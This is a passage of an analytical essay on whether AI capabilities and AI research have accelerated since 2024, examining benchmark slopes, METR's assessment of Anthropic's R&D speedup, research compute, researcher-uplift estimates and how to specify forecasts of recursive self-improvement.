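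Models may instead have kept improving at the old pace while the tests changed. A benchmark separates models sharply if most of its tasks are about equally hard for AI, because a small improvement then brings many tasks within reach at once. Such a benchmark has a steeper slope, meaning that the log odds of success rise more for each unit of ability. Suppose models gain one unit of ability every year. The log odds of success then rise by 1 a year on an older benchmark with a slope of 1, and by 2 a year on a newer one with a slope of 2. Anyone who assumed that the slopes were equal would conclude that the pace of progress had doubled when the newer benchmark came into use.

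Ho and colleagues allowed slopes to differ between benchmarks, but their penalty on extreme values made newer benchmarks look only 1.5 times as steep as older ones, instead of twice as steep. If newer benchmarks really are twice as steep, and recent models were scored only on those, the penalty would exaggerate recent progress by about a third. Correcting for this would lower the ratio of recent to earlier growth from 1.95 to about 1.5, so the penalty could explain roughly up to half of the acceleration. Whether the other half is real depends on how well the fit can distinguish faster progress from steeper benchmarks, which requires models with middling scores on both old and new benchmarks.

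The trend in time horizon could have bent for the same reason, because Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty curve has a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes in March 2023 and GPT-5's was more than two hours in August 2025, so the best models crossed most of that range during the period in dispute.

But a bend with this cause should disappear once models have left the range, and this one has not. Claude Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5, and its estimated time horizon of about 12 hours is 2.4 doublings longer, or one doubling every two and a half months. Even if its true horizon was at the bottom of METR's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, the doubling time was about five months, still shorter than the seven months before 2024.

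Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well eight growth curves forecast four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. The curves range from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each one to the data up to a certain date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process.

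Progress had sped up on the first three measures. The best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their line was two to three times as steep. The result held when Epoch AI filled in the values between releases, which prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. But several smoothly accelerating curves did well too, so the data do not show whether the pace changed once or kept rising, and only a pace that kept rising would suggest compounding.

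The mathematics index is useful evidence against the rival reading. Epoch AI built it from answers to individual questions and allowed the questions' slopes to differ by a factor of ten or more. Steeper slopes could therefore have explained the fast-rising scores, but the fit still showed an acceleration.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML index best. We would expect this if the bend in the other measures came from a changing set of tests, since WeirdML is one benchmark. Epoch AI suggests another explanation, that companies have not concentrated on training models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

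Together, these checks make it likely that progress in programming and mathematics sped up in 2024, though perhaps by less than a factor of two. They provide much less evidence about work that a computer cannot check. The acceleration may also have been temporary on some measures. The essay *METR Time Horizons* describes the 80% time horizon as nearly flat after GPT-4, then rising fast as companies expanded reinforcement learning (training by reward), then returning to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3.

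### Anthropic's threshold and Claude Mythos Preview

A second possible change of pace, beginning in late 2025, concerns Anthropic. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As paraphrased by Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

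Using the fastest earlier rate stops a company from reaching the threshold just because its progress was once slow. But someone still has to decide how long a rate must last to count as "sustained", and when AI began to contribute much. In the example at the start of this section, the fastest earlier year had a gain of 12 points if AI began to contribute much in October 2024, and 18 points if it began a year later. The slope ratio is 2.25 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

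Anthropic measures its own progress with the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of Epoch AI's ECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that the AECI contains more programming and agentic tasks, while advanced mathematics has more influence on the ECI. If so, the AECI may be better for detecting AI that speeds up AI research, but it may also exaggerate general progress if companies are working hardest on programming.

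In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the AECI trend. Anthropic calculated the slope ratio with the break at two different models:

| Break at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The baselines are almost the same, but moving the break by one model more than doubles the ratio. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the second calculation turns one large gain over a short time into a yearly rate.

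Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7. It compared both models with a straight line through its eight best models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 was 1 point above it, which is less than a month ahead and within the margin of error.

Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio, because Anthropic counts only models that score higher than all earlier ones. This rule is reasonable for tracking the best model, but it leaves out evidence about the company's pace. Mythos Preview belonged to a new and larger class of models, and its high score might have been a one-time gain from size. Opus 4.7's near-normal score was consistent with this, but also with a lasting acceleration that had only just begun, since Mythos Preview had had little time to help develop Opus 4.7.

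A one-time jump can look like a change of slope. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, jumps by 6 points in April and then continues at 15 points a year. Over the year that includes the jump it gains 21 points, so the slope ratio is 1.4, although the pace was the same before and after. The next year it gains 15 points, and the ratio falls back to 1. Distinguishing a jump from a lasting change of slope therefore requires data from models released after the jump.

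### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, included such models. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR also received scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models itself. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

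METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated that AECI scores have since risen 1.9 times as fast as they did during the baseline period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of models. It also leaves out the choice of method. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed gave slope ratios from 1.1, which means progress hardly sped up, to 2.9, which means its pace almost tripled. METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, which is the problem of unequal units again.

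METR also considered interviews and other internal evidence alongside the AECI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the baseline period, and guessed that AI caused most of the speedup. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

Outsiders cannot fully check this judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could speed up other developers. Publishing everything would have let other researchers interpret the evidence themselves, though it might not have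 settled the matter, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Accounts of the result have already used different baselines. Cotra describes the baseline as the previous twelve months, but METR used a 19-month period. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was working around twice as quickly as a year earlier. But on METR's fitted line, the faster pace had already begun by November 2025, so a literal comparison with a year earlier would show no speedup.

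### A baseline for the company or for the industry

When METR included models from all developers, the slope ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that Anthropic's comparatively slow past growth could have inflated METR's main estimate.

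After METR's study came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist separated the public ECI scores by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The 2024 acceleration is mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no speedup that year, but their slope roughly doubles in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two, rather than the industry's best models speeding up twice, to four times the original pace. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may be the same gain from training reasoning models that OpenAI got a year earlier.

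This would help to explain METR's lower figure for the whole industry. A baseline starting in March 2024 begins almost exactly at the industry's earlier break, so it already includes OpenAI's faster pace. For Anthropic alone, the same dates cover a period before its break. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI research as a whole is accelerating should therefore give more weight to the industry's 1.4 than to Anthropic's 1.9. The higher figure is still the relevant one for how much Anthropic's models can contribute to its own research, but part of it may reflect Anthropic catching up.

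If Anthropic made a one-time gain, its AECI should keep rising at about the new rate, or slow down. If its models are speeding up their own development enough for the gains to compound, the rate should rise again without another new training method to explain it.

### What Anthropic reported in August

Three months before METR's study, Anthropic had published a lower figure in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to Benzinga's (2026) summary of the report, AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was also less confident in this assessment than before, because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate and no longer registered further improvement.

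The private version that METR read gave an estimate closer to the threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

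The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2 in practice, but the two values fall on opposite sides of a threshold in Anthropic's policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concludes from the November findings that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

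That conclusion fits METR's overall judgement better than it fits the slope ratio alone. The main estimate of 1.9 is below 2, and its confidence interval includes values on both sides of 2. METR's baseline is also an average over 19 months, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic progressed faster than average for a sustained part of that period without much help from AI, the policy's ratio would be lower than 1.9. If AI was already helping a lot by the middle of 2025, the rate before it helped may have been slower than the average, which would make the ratio higher.

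Anthropic's statement in August also compared the present pace with what it would be now without AI, whereas a slope ratio compares it with the past pace. Suppose a company used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 28, but would gain only 12 without AI because ideas have become harder to find. Progress is then 1.9 times as fast as before and 2.3 times as fast as it would be without AI. If the company has also hired many more researchers, so that it would gain 20 points without AI, the second multiple is only 1.4.

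### How a baseline can mislead

Release timing alone can make the pace of progress appear to double. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months, each 7.5 points better than the last, which is a steady 15 points a year. It releases the first and third on time but holds the second back for two months. Going by release dates, the first gain took eight months and the second took four, so the pace appears to rise from 11.25 to 22.5 points a year. Comparing periods that each contain several releases reduces the effect of such delays.

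Dating a model from when most employees could first use it avoids the delay before release and lets analysts include models the company never released. METR had such dates for Anthropic. But analysts have to use the same kind of date in both periods. If two models became available inside a company 12 months apart and the second scores 20 points higher, the pace is 20 points a year. Dating the first by its public release two months later, but the second by its internal availability, shortens the gap to 10 months and raises the apparent pace to 24 points a year.

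Unreleased models can also change the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no change in slope afterwards. Adding recent internal models makes that explanation hard to maintain and raises the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9. There could still have been both a jump and a steeper slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well.

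A few extra models may add little new evidence. Two of the unreleased models on METR's graph have the same dates as public ones and scores within 2 points of them. dprkay infers that they are different versions of the same underlying models. If so, they mostly repeat what the public models had already shown. With few independent data points, an error in one score can also change the result substantially. If an index has risen 29 points in the past year, against a baseline of 15 a year, an error of 3 points either way in the latest score could put the slope ratio anywhere from 1.7 to 2.1.

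Choosing the break date after looking at the scores adds to the risk of a false alarm. An analyst who starts the new period just before an unusually good model will get a steep slope even if the next few models return to the old trend, as the two calculations for Mythos Preview show. A forecaster can avoid this by naming the date before the scores exist. For example, if Anthropic's pace is rising with each generation of models, its AECI should gain more points in 2027 than in 2026.

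## Separating AI's contribution from compute and people

A company's progress can speed up because it hires faster, buys more chips or adopts a new training method. A speedup is evidence of recursive self-improvement only if AI caused it. To measure AI's contribution, analysts use a model of how research works to estimate how fast the company would have progressed over the same months with the same staff and compute but no help from AI.

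Several of them use a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

pace of software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Software progress here means growth in algorithmic efficiency. Labour is the effective output of the research staff, including what AI adds, and research compute is the computing power they use for experiments. Doubling labour alone raises the pace of software progress by 46%, doubling research compute alone raises it by 37%, and doubling both doubles it.

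Hiring can produce a speedup without any AI. Suppose a company's staff usually doubles every year but triples this year. Labour ends the year at 1.5 times its old trend, and the pace is about 25% higher than it would have been. The formula would give the same result if AI had instead made each researcher 1.5 times as productive, so we can't tell from the pace alone which of the two happened.

### METR's estimate of 80%

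METR's study of Anthropic found that progress had roughly doubled in pace. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, it multiplies the pace by about 1.74 and everything else multiplies it by about 1.15, which together give the factor of 2.

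The estimate is for autumn 2026. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025. The training of reasoning models, which nostalgebraist proposed as the cause, could therefore have started it, even if AI now sustains most of the acceleration.

Little of the basis for the 80% is public. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Training compute was an obvious possible explanation. In the spring, Todd suggested that Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of it for Claude Mythos Preview, whose price was about five times higher, which suggests a model about five times as large. At 15 ECI points for every tenfold increase in compute, a fivefold increase would add about 10 points.

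According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 computing operations in training, and often considerably fewer. This fits METR's finding, but Mythos Preview could be an exception, since Anthropic said "most" and not "all".

The other public evidence comes from interviews. One researcher said they could "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another said that code was no longer a bottleneck but that ideas and compute still were. These remarks describe how AI helps but don't measure how much. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so most of its effect must come from helping people. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause.

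### Research compute that grows because of AI

Progress that training compute doesn't explain may still come from research compute. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, explain that the training run that produces a released model is only the last step of its development. Before that, companies use compute to run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release.

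Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic's R&D compute must have grown in response to AI. Suppose AI doubles the output of Anthropic's researchers. They then have twice as many ideas to test, and under Greenblatt's formula an additional chip for experiments becomes 1.46 times as valuable. If chip prices stay the same, Anthropic gains by adding more chips until the value of an additional one falls back to its original level, which happens when R&D compute has also doubled. The pace of software progress then doubles too, with 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms, coming from AI and 45% from compute.

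Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) summarizes the argument and gives Tadepalli's resulting figures. Splitting METR's 80% in the ratio 55 to 45 attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute. The remaining 20% has some other cause.

In a doubling of the pace, these shares correspond to factors of about 1.36 for AI, 1.28 for research compute and 1.15 for everything else. AI's share of the speedup still depends on which comparison we make:

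| Comparison | Pace (old pace = 1) | AI's share of the speedup |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 2.00 | |
| Remove AI and the compute added because of it | 1.15 | 85% |
| Remove AI but keep that compute | 1.47 | 53% |
| Start from the old pace and add only AI | 1.36 | 36% |

Every row uses the same facts, but the shares differ because the factors multiply, so AI adds more to the pace at a company that also has extra compute. Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half holds when we divide the logarithm of the speedup among the factors, but not when we remove AI and keep the compute. A forecaster can avoid this ambiguity by predicting the pace in a specific comparison, such as without AI but with the same compute, instead of predicting a percentage share.

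Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of the extra research compute, since the compute was worth adding only once AI had arrived. In that case the two estimates don't conflict, because METR's would measure AI's overall effect on Anthropic and Tadepalli's would measure only its direct effect. Self-sustaining acceleration is defined with compute held fixed, so the direct effect is the relevant one there. The distinction also matters for regulation, because a limit on research compute would slow progress more if much of the speedup depends on that compute.

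The main weakness of the argument is that Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from what a sensible company would do. Anthropic has not published the figure. Adding research compute means buying more chips or taking them from training and paying customers, and either may get more expensive as research compute grows. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI would get 80% of the credit it shares with compute only if the cost of an additional chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. Doubling researchers' output would then lead to only about 23% more research compute.

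The 80% figure could also be right if Anthropic was slow to reallocate its chips, but then it would have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe. A much larger exponent for labour would also support the figure, but Epoch AI's estimates suggest a smaller one, since companies spend less on staff than on research compute.

METR found no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli reads this as a sign that Anthropic can add compute when researchers need it. That is plausible, but a company can have enough compute without having increased it faster than before.

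### From doubled progress to a tenfold researcher uplift

Cotra uses METR's result to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the effective output of research staff. She argues that the uplift must be much larger than two, because researchers are only one input to progress.

| Quantity | Main assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | METR's result is right | 2 times the old pace |
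| Progress in algorithms | Training compute keeps growing at its old rate | 2 to 3 times |
| Researcher uplift needed at first | Labour and research compute matter equally, and research compute stays on its old trend | 4 to 9 times |
| Researcher uplift needed now | Ideas get harder to find, and human staff keeps growing at its old rate | About 10 times |

Effective compute grows through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each adds 1 unit of growth a year on a logarithmic scale, for a total of 2. To double the total to 4 while training compute still adds 1, algorithms have to add 3, three times as much as before. If algorithms supplied two thirds of the original growth, they have to speed up 2.5-fold. Cotra gives about 2.5 to 3 as a reasonable range for this algorithmic speedup, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the overall speedup and AI's share of it are both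 uncertain.

The range of 4 to 9 comes from squaring the speedup. If labour and research compute each have an exponent of 0.5, and research compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise fourfold to double the pace and ninefold to triple it. With Greenblatt's exponents, the range is slightly lower, at 3.5 to 7.4.

Tadepalli's argument lowers the required uplift much more. If research compute rises by the same factor as researchers' output, a twofold uplift is enough to double the pace of software progress and a threefold uplift to triple it. The required range therefore falls from 4–9 to 2–3.

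Cotra's final increase, to about 10, allows for the discoveries Anthropic has already made at the faster pace, which may have made the next ones harder to find. Suppose a sixfold uplift was enough at first, but the same pace now takes 1.3 times as much combined research effort. With research compute on its old trend, labour has to rise by a factor of 1.3 squared, or about 1.7, and six times 1.7 is about 10. Nobody has measured how much harder discoveries have become to find, and Cotra says the true uplift could be substantially higher or lower.

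A tenfold uplift in this sense is like letting every researcher do ten days of work in one day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because some of their work would be duplicated. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models. The agreement is striking, but such reports have been unreliable.

### What staff surveys can show

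In the earlier poll, 130 Anthropic staff reported a median productivity gain of four times, but it is unclear what they meant by this. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the figure strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if its employees did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay considers a gain of that size very unlikely. Respondents may instead have meant that they produced four times as much output, some of which they wouldn't have bothered to produce without AI.

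METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company had used in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on other evidence. It recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, which would reduce some of these errors but would still depend on people knowing how much AI speeds them up.

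People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. METR (2025) ran a randomised trial in which software developers were allowed to use AI on some tasks and not on others. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it provides almost no evidence of how useful AI is now. The gap between the developers' beliefs and their measured speed is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

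METR (2026) collected new data on developers but could no longer measure the effect in the same way. Kwa, a researcher at METR, explains that developers had come to prefer working with AI so strongly that a randomised trial was not possible. In a survey, participants estimated their own uplift at around two. Their reluctance to work without AI suggests that the tools had become more useful, though developers also liked using AI in 2025, when it slowed them down.

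Even with enough participants, a trial can underestimate the gain from AI. This will happen if the developers who gain most refuse to join because they might have to work without AI, or if they keep the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial. METR has also explored an approach that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. Amy Deng examined 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff using Claude Code to see whether the transcripts could be used to set an upper limit on the productivity gain.

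### An estimate from the amount of code

Kwa instead starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on coding and half on everything else, and AI helps only with the coding. In the simplest model, research output is the square root of the amount of code times the square root of the amount of other work. Eight times as much code then gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

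The obvious worry is that additional code may be of little use without more ideas and analysis. Kwa varied how easily code can replace other work, using the elasticity of substitution, σ, and found that the result barely changed:

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

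When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less of their time coding as AI speeds it up. Merging eight times as much code would then require an extremely large speedup in coding, which would free a lot of time for other work. When code is a good substitute, a smaller speedup is enough, because researchers spend more of their time coding. The two effects nearly cancel when code output has risen about eightfold, but this is partly luck and may not hold for other increases.

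The calculation is much more sensitive to the value of the code. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who could be compared added about 1.8 times as much code per task when they used AI, although the uncertainty was large. Correcting for that would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.1. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it has almost no value, useful output has risen only 2.7-fold, and the uplift is about 1.6.

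Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times its old level. It rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level in the next two quarters. There are also reasons to expect a higher uplift. If AI makes work other than coding 1.3 times as fast, the estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR think one measure is not enough to support such a firm conclusion.

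An uplift of 2.5 seems hard to reconcile with Cotra's 10, and some of the difference may be real, because the code figures are from the second quarter of 2026 and METR finished its study in October. Research compute could account for much of the rest. If algorithms supplied between half and two thirds of the original growth in effective compute, Greenblatt's formula gives these results for an uplift of 2.5:

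| Research compute | Pace of software progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| On its old trend | 1.7 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 2.5 times above its old trend | 2.5 | 1.75 to 2.0 |

In the first case, AI explains less than half of the speedup. The second case matches METR's slope ratio of 1.9 without a tenfold uplift. Both cases ignore that ideas are getting harder to find, which would lower the overall pace. The code figures therefore fit METR's estimate of 80% only if the uplift has risen a lot since the spring, is much larger outside coding, or METR's 80% includes research compute that Anthropic added because of AI.

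### Measures that companies could publish

Much of this uncertainty comes from numbers that AI companies have or could collect. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measures of how far AI has taken over AI research, and of its effects on progress and human oversight. Several of their measures would help to separate the causes of a speedup:

| Measure | How it would help |
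|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Shows whether faster hiring could explain the speedup |
| Distribution of compute | Shows whether research compute grew faster than before |
| Capital share of research spending | Shows how spending has shifted from staff to computing |
| How researchers spend their time | Tests assumptions about which work AI has taken over |
| Staff surveys | Show which teams think AI has helped them most |
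| Randomised trials comparing humans and AI | Measure performance without relying on opinion |

Chan and colleagues consider the first three relatively easy for companies to track. Measuring time allocation takes more work, perhaps with time-tracking software, and running trials takes much more. Outsiders could estimate staff numbers and the distribution of compute from public sources. Companies could report commercially sensitive figures to a government in confidence, and the government could publish industry totals.

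Data on how Anthropic distributes its compute would do the most to settle the disagreement over the 80%. If its research compute stayed on the old trend, Tadepalli's explanation fails and AI's direct effect must be larger. If research compute rose well above the trend, Cotra's squaring step exaggerates the uplift. Data on how researchers spend their time would test Kwa's model. Spending about half their time on coding, as before, would be consistent with a σ of about 1, while a fall to 17% would point to a σ of about 0.5.

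Chan and colleagues stress that no single measure is enough. For example, capital share can rise because AI does more of the research or because experiments have become larger. Even outsiders with unusual access may not get every figure they want. Bot Mutiny reports that METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped this part of the study before METR reached a conclusion.

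### Experiments that could identify the cause

A company could learn more by changing the inputs deliberately. It could group similar research projects and choose at random which of them work without AI for three months. To compare the results, it could train a model with and without each team's discoveries and measure how much compute they save. Varying the compute for experiments at the same time would separate the two causes. If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive, Greenblatt's formula predicts the following pace for each group:

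| | Normal research compute | Double research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| With AI | 1.7 | 2.3 |

Under the formula, AI multiplies the pace by the same factor in both columns. If AI helped much more in the double-compute column, that would suggest that compute is a bottleneck and that the formula understates how much researchers and chips depend on each other. A company that tested only one input could not detect this.

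Teams without AI would still benefit from tools and code that AI had written earlier, so the experiment would understate AI's total contribution. Researchers might also refuse to take part, as developers in METR's study did. They would probably object less to using last year's model. Comparing them with teams using the current model would measure the effect of the newer model's improvement over the older one, and the strength of the feedback loop depends on that effect.

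The company would also have to fix each team's supply of chips. Otherwise, if only one team out of fifty gets AI, it may speed up a great deal by borrowing idle chips from the others. If all fifty get AI, they compete for the same chips and each gains less. Even with fixed supplies, a three-month trial would miss most of the slowdown that comes as the easier ideas run out.

A less disruptive option is to stagger the release of a new internal model. If a company gives the model to some teams a month before the others, it can compare the two groups' progress during that month without taking AI away from anyone. It has to choose the early teams at random, because managers would otherwise tend to favour the teams already making the fastest progress.

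## Fixing the period, the threshold and the resolution rule

Naming the start date in advance stops an analyst from choosing a convenient break in the trend. The end date needs to be late enough that steady and accelerating growth predict clearly different scores, so the outcome can favour one over the other, but early enough that people can still use the result.

### How long rival curves stay together

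Suppose two forecasters agree that a quantity A is now doubling once a year. One expects exponential growth, dA/dt = kA. The other expects dA/dt = kA^1.2, so that the proportional growth rate increases slightly as A rises. Both set k = ln 2 and start from A = 1. The exponential curve is A = 2^t, with t in years. The other curve is A = (1 − 0.2kt)^(−5), which goes to infinity after about 7.2 years, at t = 1/(0.2k).

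| Years | Exponential | dA/dt = kA^1.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.1 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 8 | 14.7 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 16 | 57 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 368 | 11.5 |

A one-year forecast would be almost useless, because the curves differ by only 5% after a year. The period needed depends on the measurement error. If a measurement can be too high or too low by a factor of up to 1.2, a single value can fit both curves until they differ by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. A measurement is sure to rule out one of them only after about two years and five months, when they reach that gap.

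| Possible error in either direction | Gap needed between the curves | First useful date |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.05 | 1.10 | 1 year 4 months |
| Factor of 1.2 | 1.44 | 2 years 5 months |
| Factor of 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 years 4 months |

METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was much wider, from 5.3 to 66 hours. With that much uncertainty, the first useful date would be about five years away, only two years before the accelerating curve reaches infinity.

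These dates scale with the initial doubling time. For the task time horizon, which doubles about every 3.6 months instead of every year, two years and five months becomes less than nine months, and five years becomes about 18 months.

The calculation also assumes that both forecasters have committed to a value of k. If the forecaster who expects exponential growth can change the rate afterwards, growth of 2.25-fold a year would fit the measurements for about three years and three months. A forecast should therefore fix in advance either the rate or the rule for estimating it from the baseline.

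A stronger feedback loop is easier to detect but leaves less time to respond. If the exponent is 1.5 instead of 1.2, the curves separate after one year and five months, given the same error of 1.2. But the accelerating curve goes to infinity after 2.9 years, so only a year and a half remains, compared with nearly five years for an exponent of 1.2.

### Four published forecasts, field by field

Few published forecasts specify enough for a calculation like this. The four below come from different traditions. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test for a slow AI "takeoff". *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in 2025. OpenAI has set dated goals for automating research. Cotra extrapolated from METR's findings about Anthropic in November 2026.

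| Field | Christiano | *AI 2027* | OpenAI | Cotra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | World output | Skill at coding, AI research and finally all mental work | Skill at research | AI capability |
| Threshold | A doubling in four years before the first doubling in one | A "superhuman coder", a "superhuman AI researcher" and later stages | An intern-level assistant, then a "legitimate AI researcher" | Superintelligence |
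| Baseline | None needed | The best human engineers and researchers | Human interns and researchers | Anthropic's earlier pace |
| Cause | Any | Automated AI research | Any | Acceleration that compounds |
| Date | None | 2027 | September 2026 and March 2028 | Within a year |
| Probability | None in the criterion | Given in later revisions | "Plausible" | None in the headline claim |
| Judge | None named | None named | OpenAI, in practice | None named |
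| Status in December 2026 | Neither doubling has happened | Not yet due | Intern goal declared met; researcher goal not yet due | Not yet due |

Christiano's criterion, which Cunningham quotes, uses the best-defined quantity, world output, which has a true zero and so can meaningfully be said to double. The takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and fast otherwise. "Slow" is relative, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and the economist William Nordhaus uses the word "Singularity" for growth above 20%.

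Small errors in the statistics could change whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow. Suppose output grows by 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% in successive years and then doubles in the fifth. Output grows 1.94-fold over the first four years, so the takeoff is fast. If the second, third and fourth growth rates were each 2 percentage points higher, output would grow 2.04-fold over those four years and the takeoff would be slow.

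The criterion can also be met by growth that has nothing to do with AI. If a catastrophe halved world output and the economy recovered within a year, output would double in that year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth avoids this problem by requiring output to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. The lack of a date in Christiano's criterion is harder to fix, because without one, no amount of ordinary growth can settle the question.

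### Thresholds that move

*AI 2027* predicted that its milestones would follow one another within months during 2027, but their definitions have since changed. A superhuman AI researcher originally had to match the best human in the field, work faster and cost little enough for a company to run many copies. A version from December 2025 requires it to be 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents. An AI that worked ten times as fast as the best human, in thousands of copies, would meet the original definition but not the later one.

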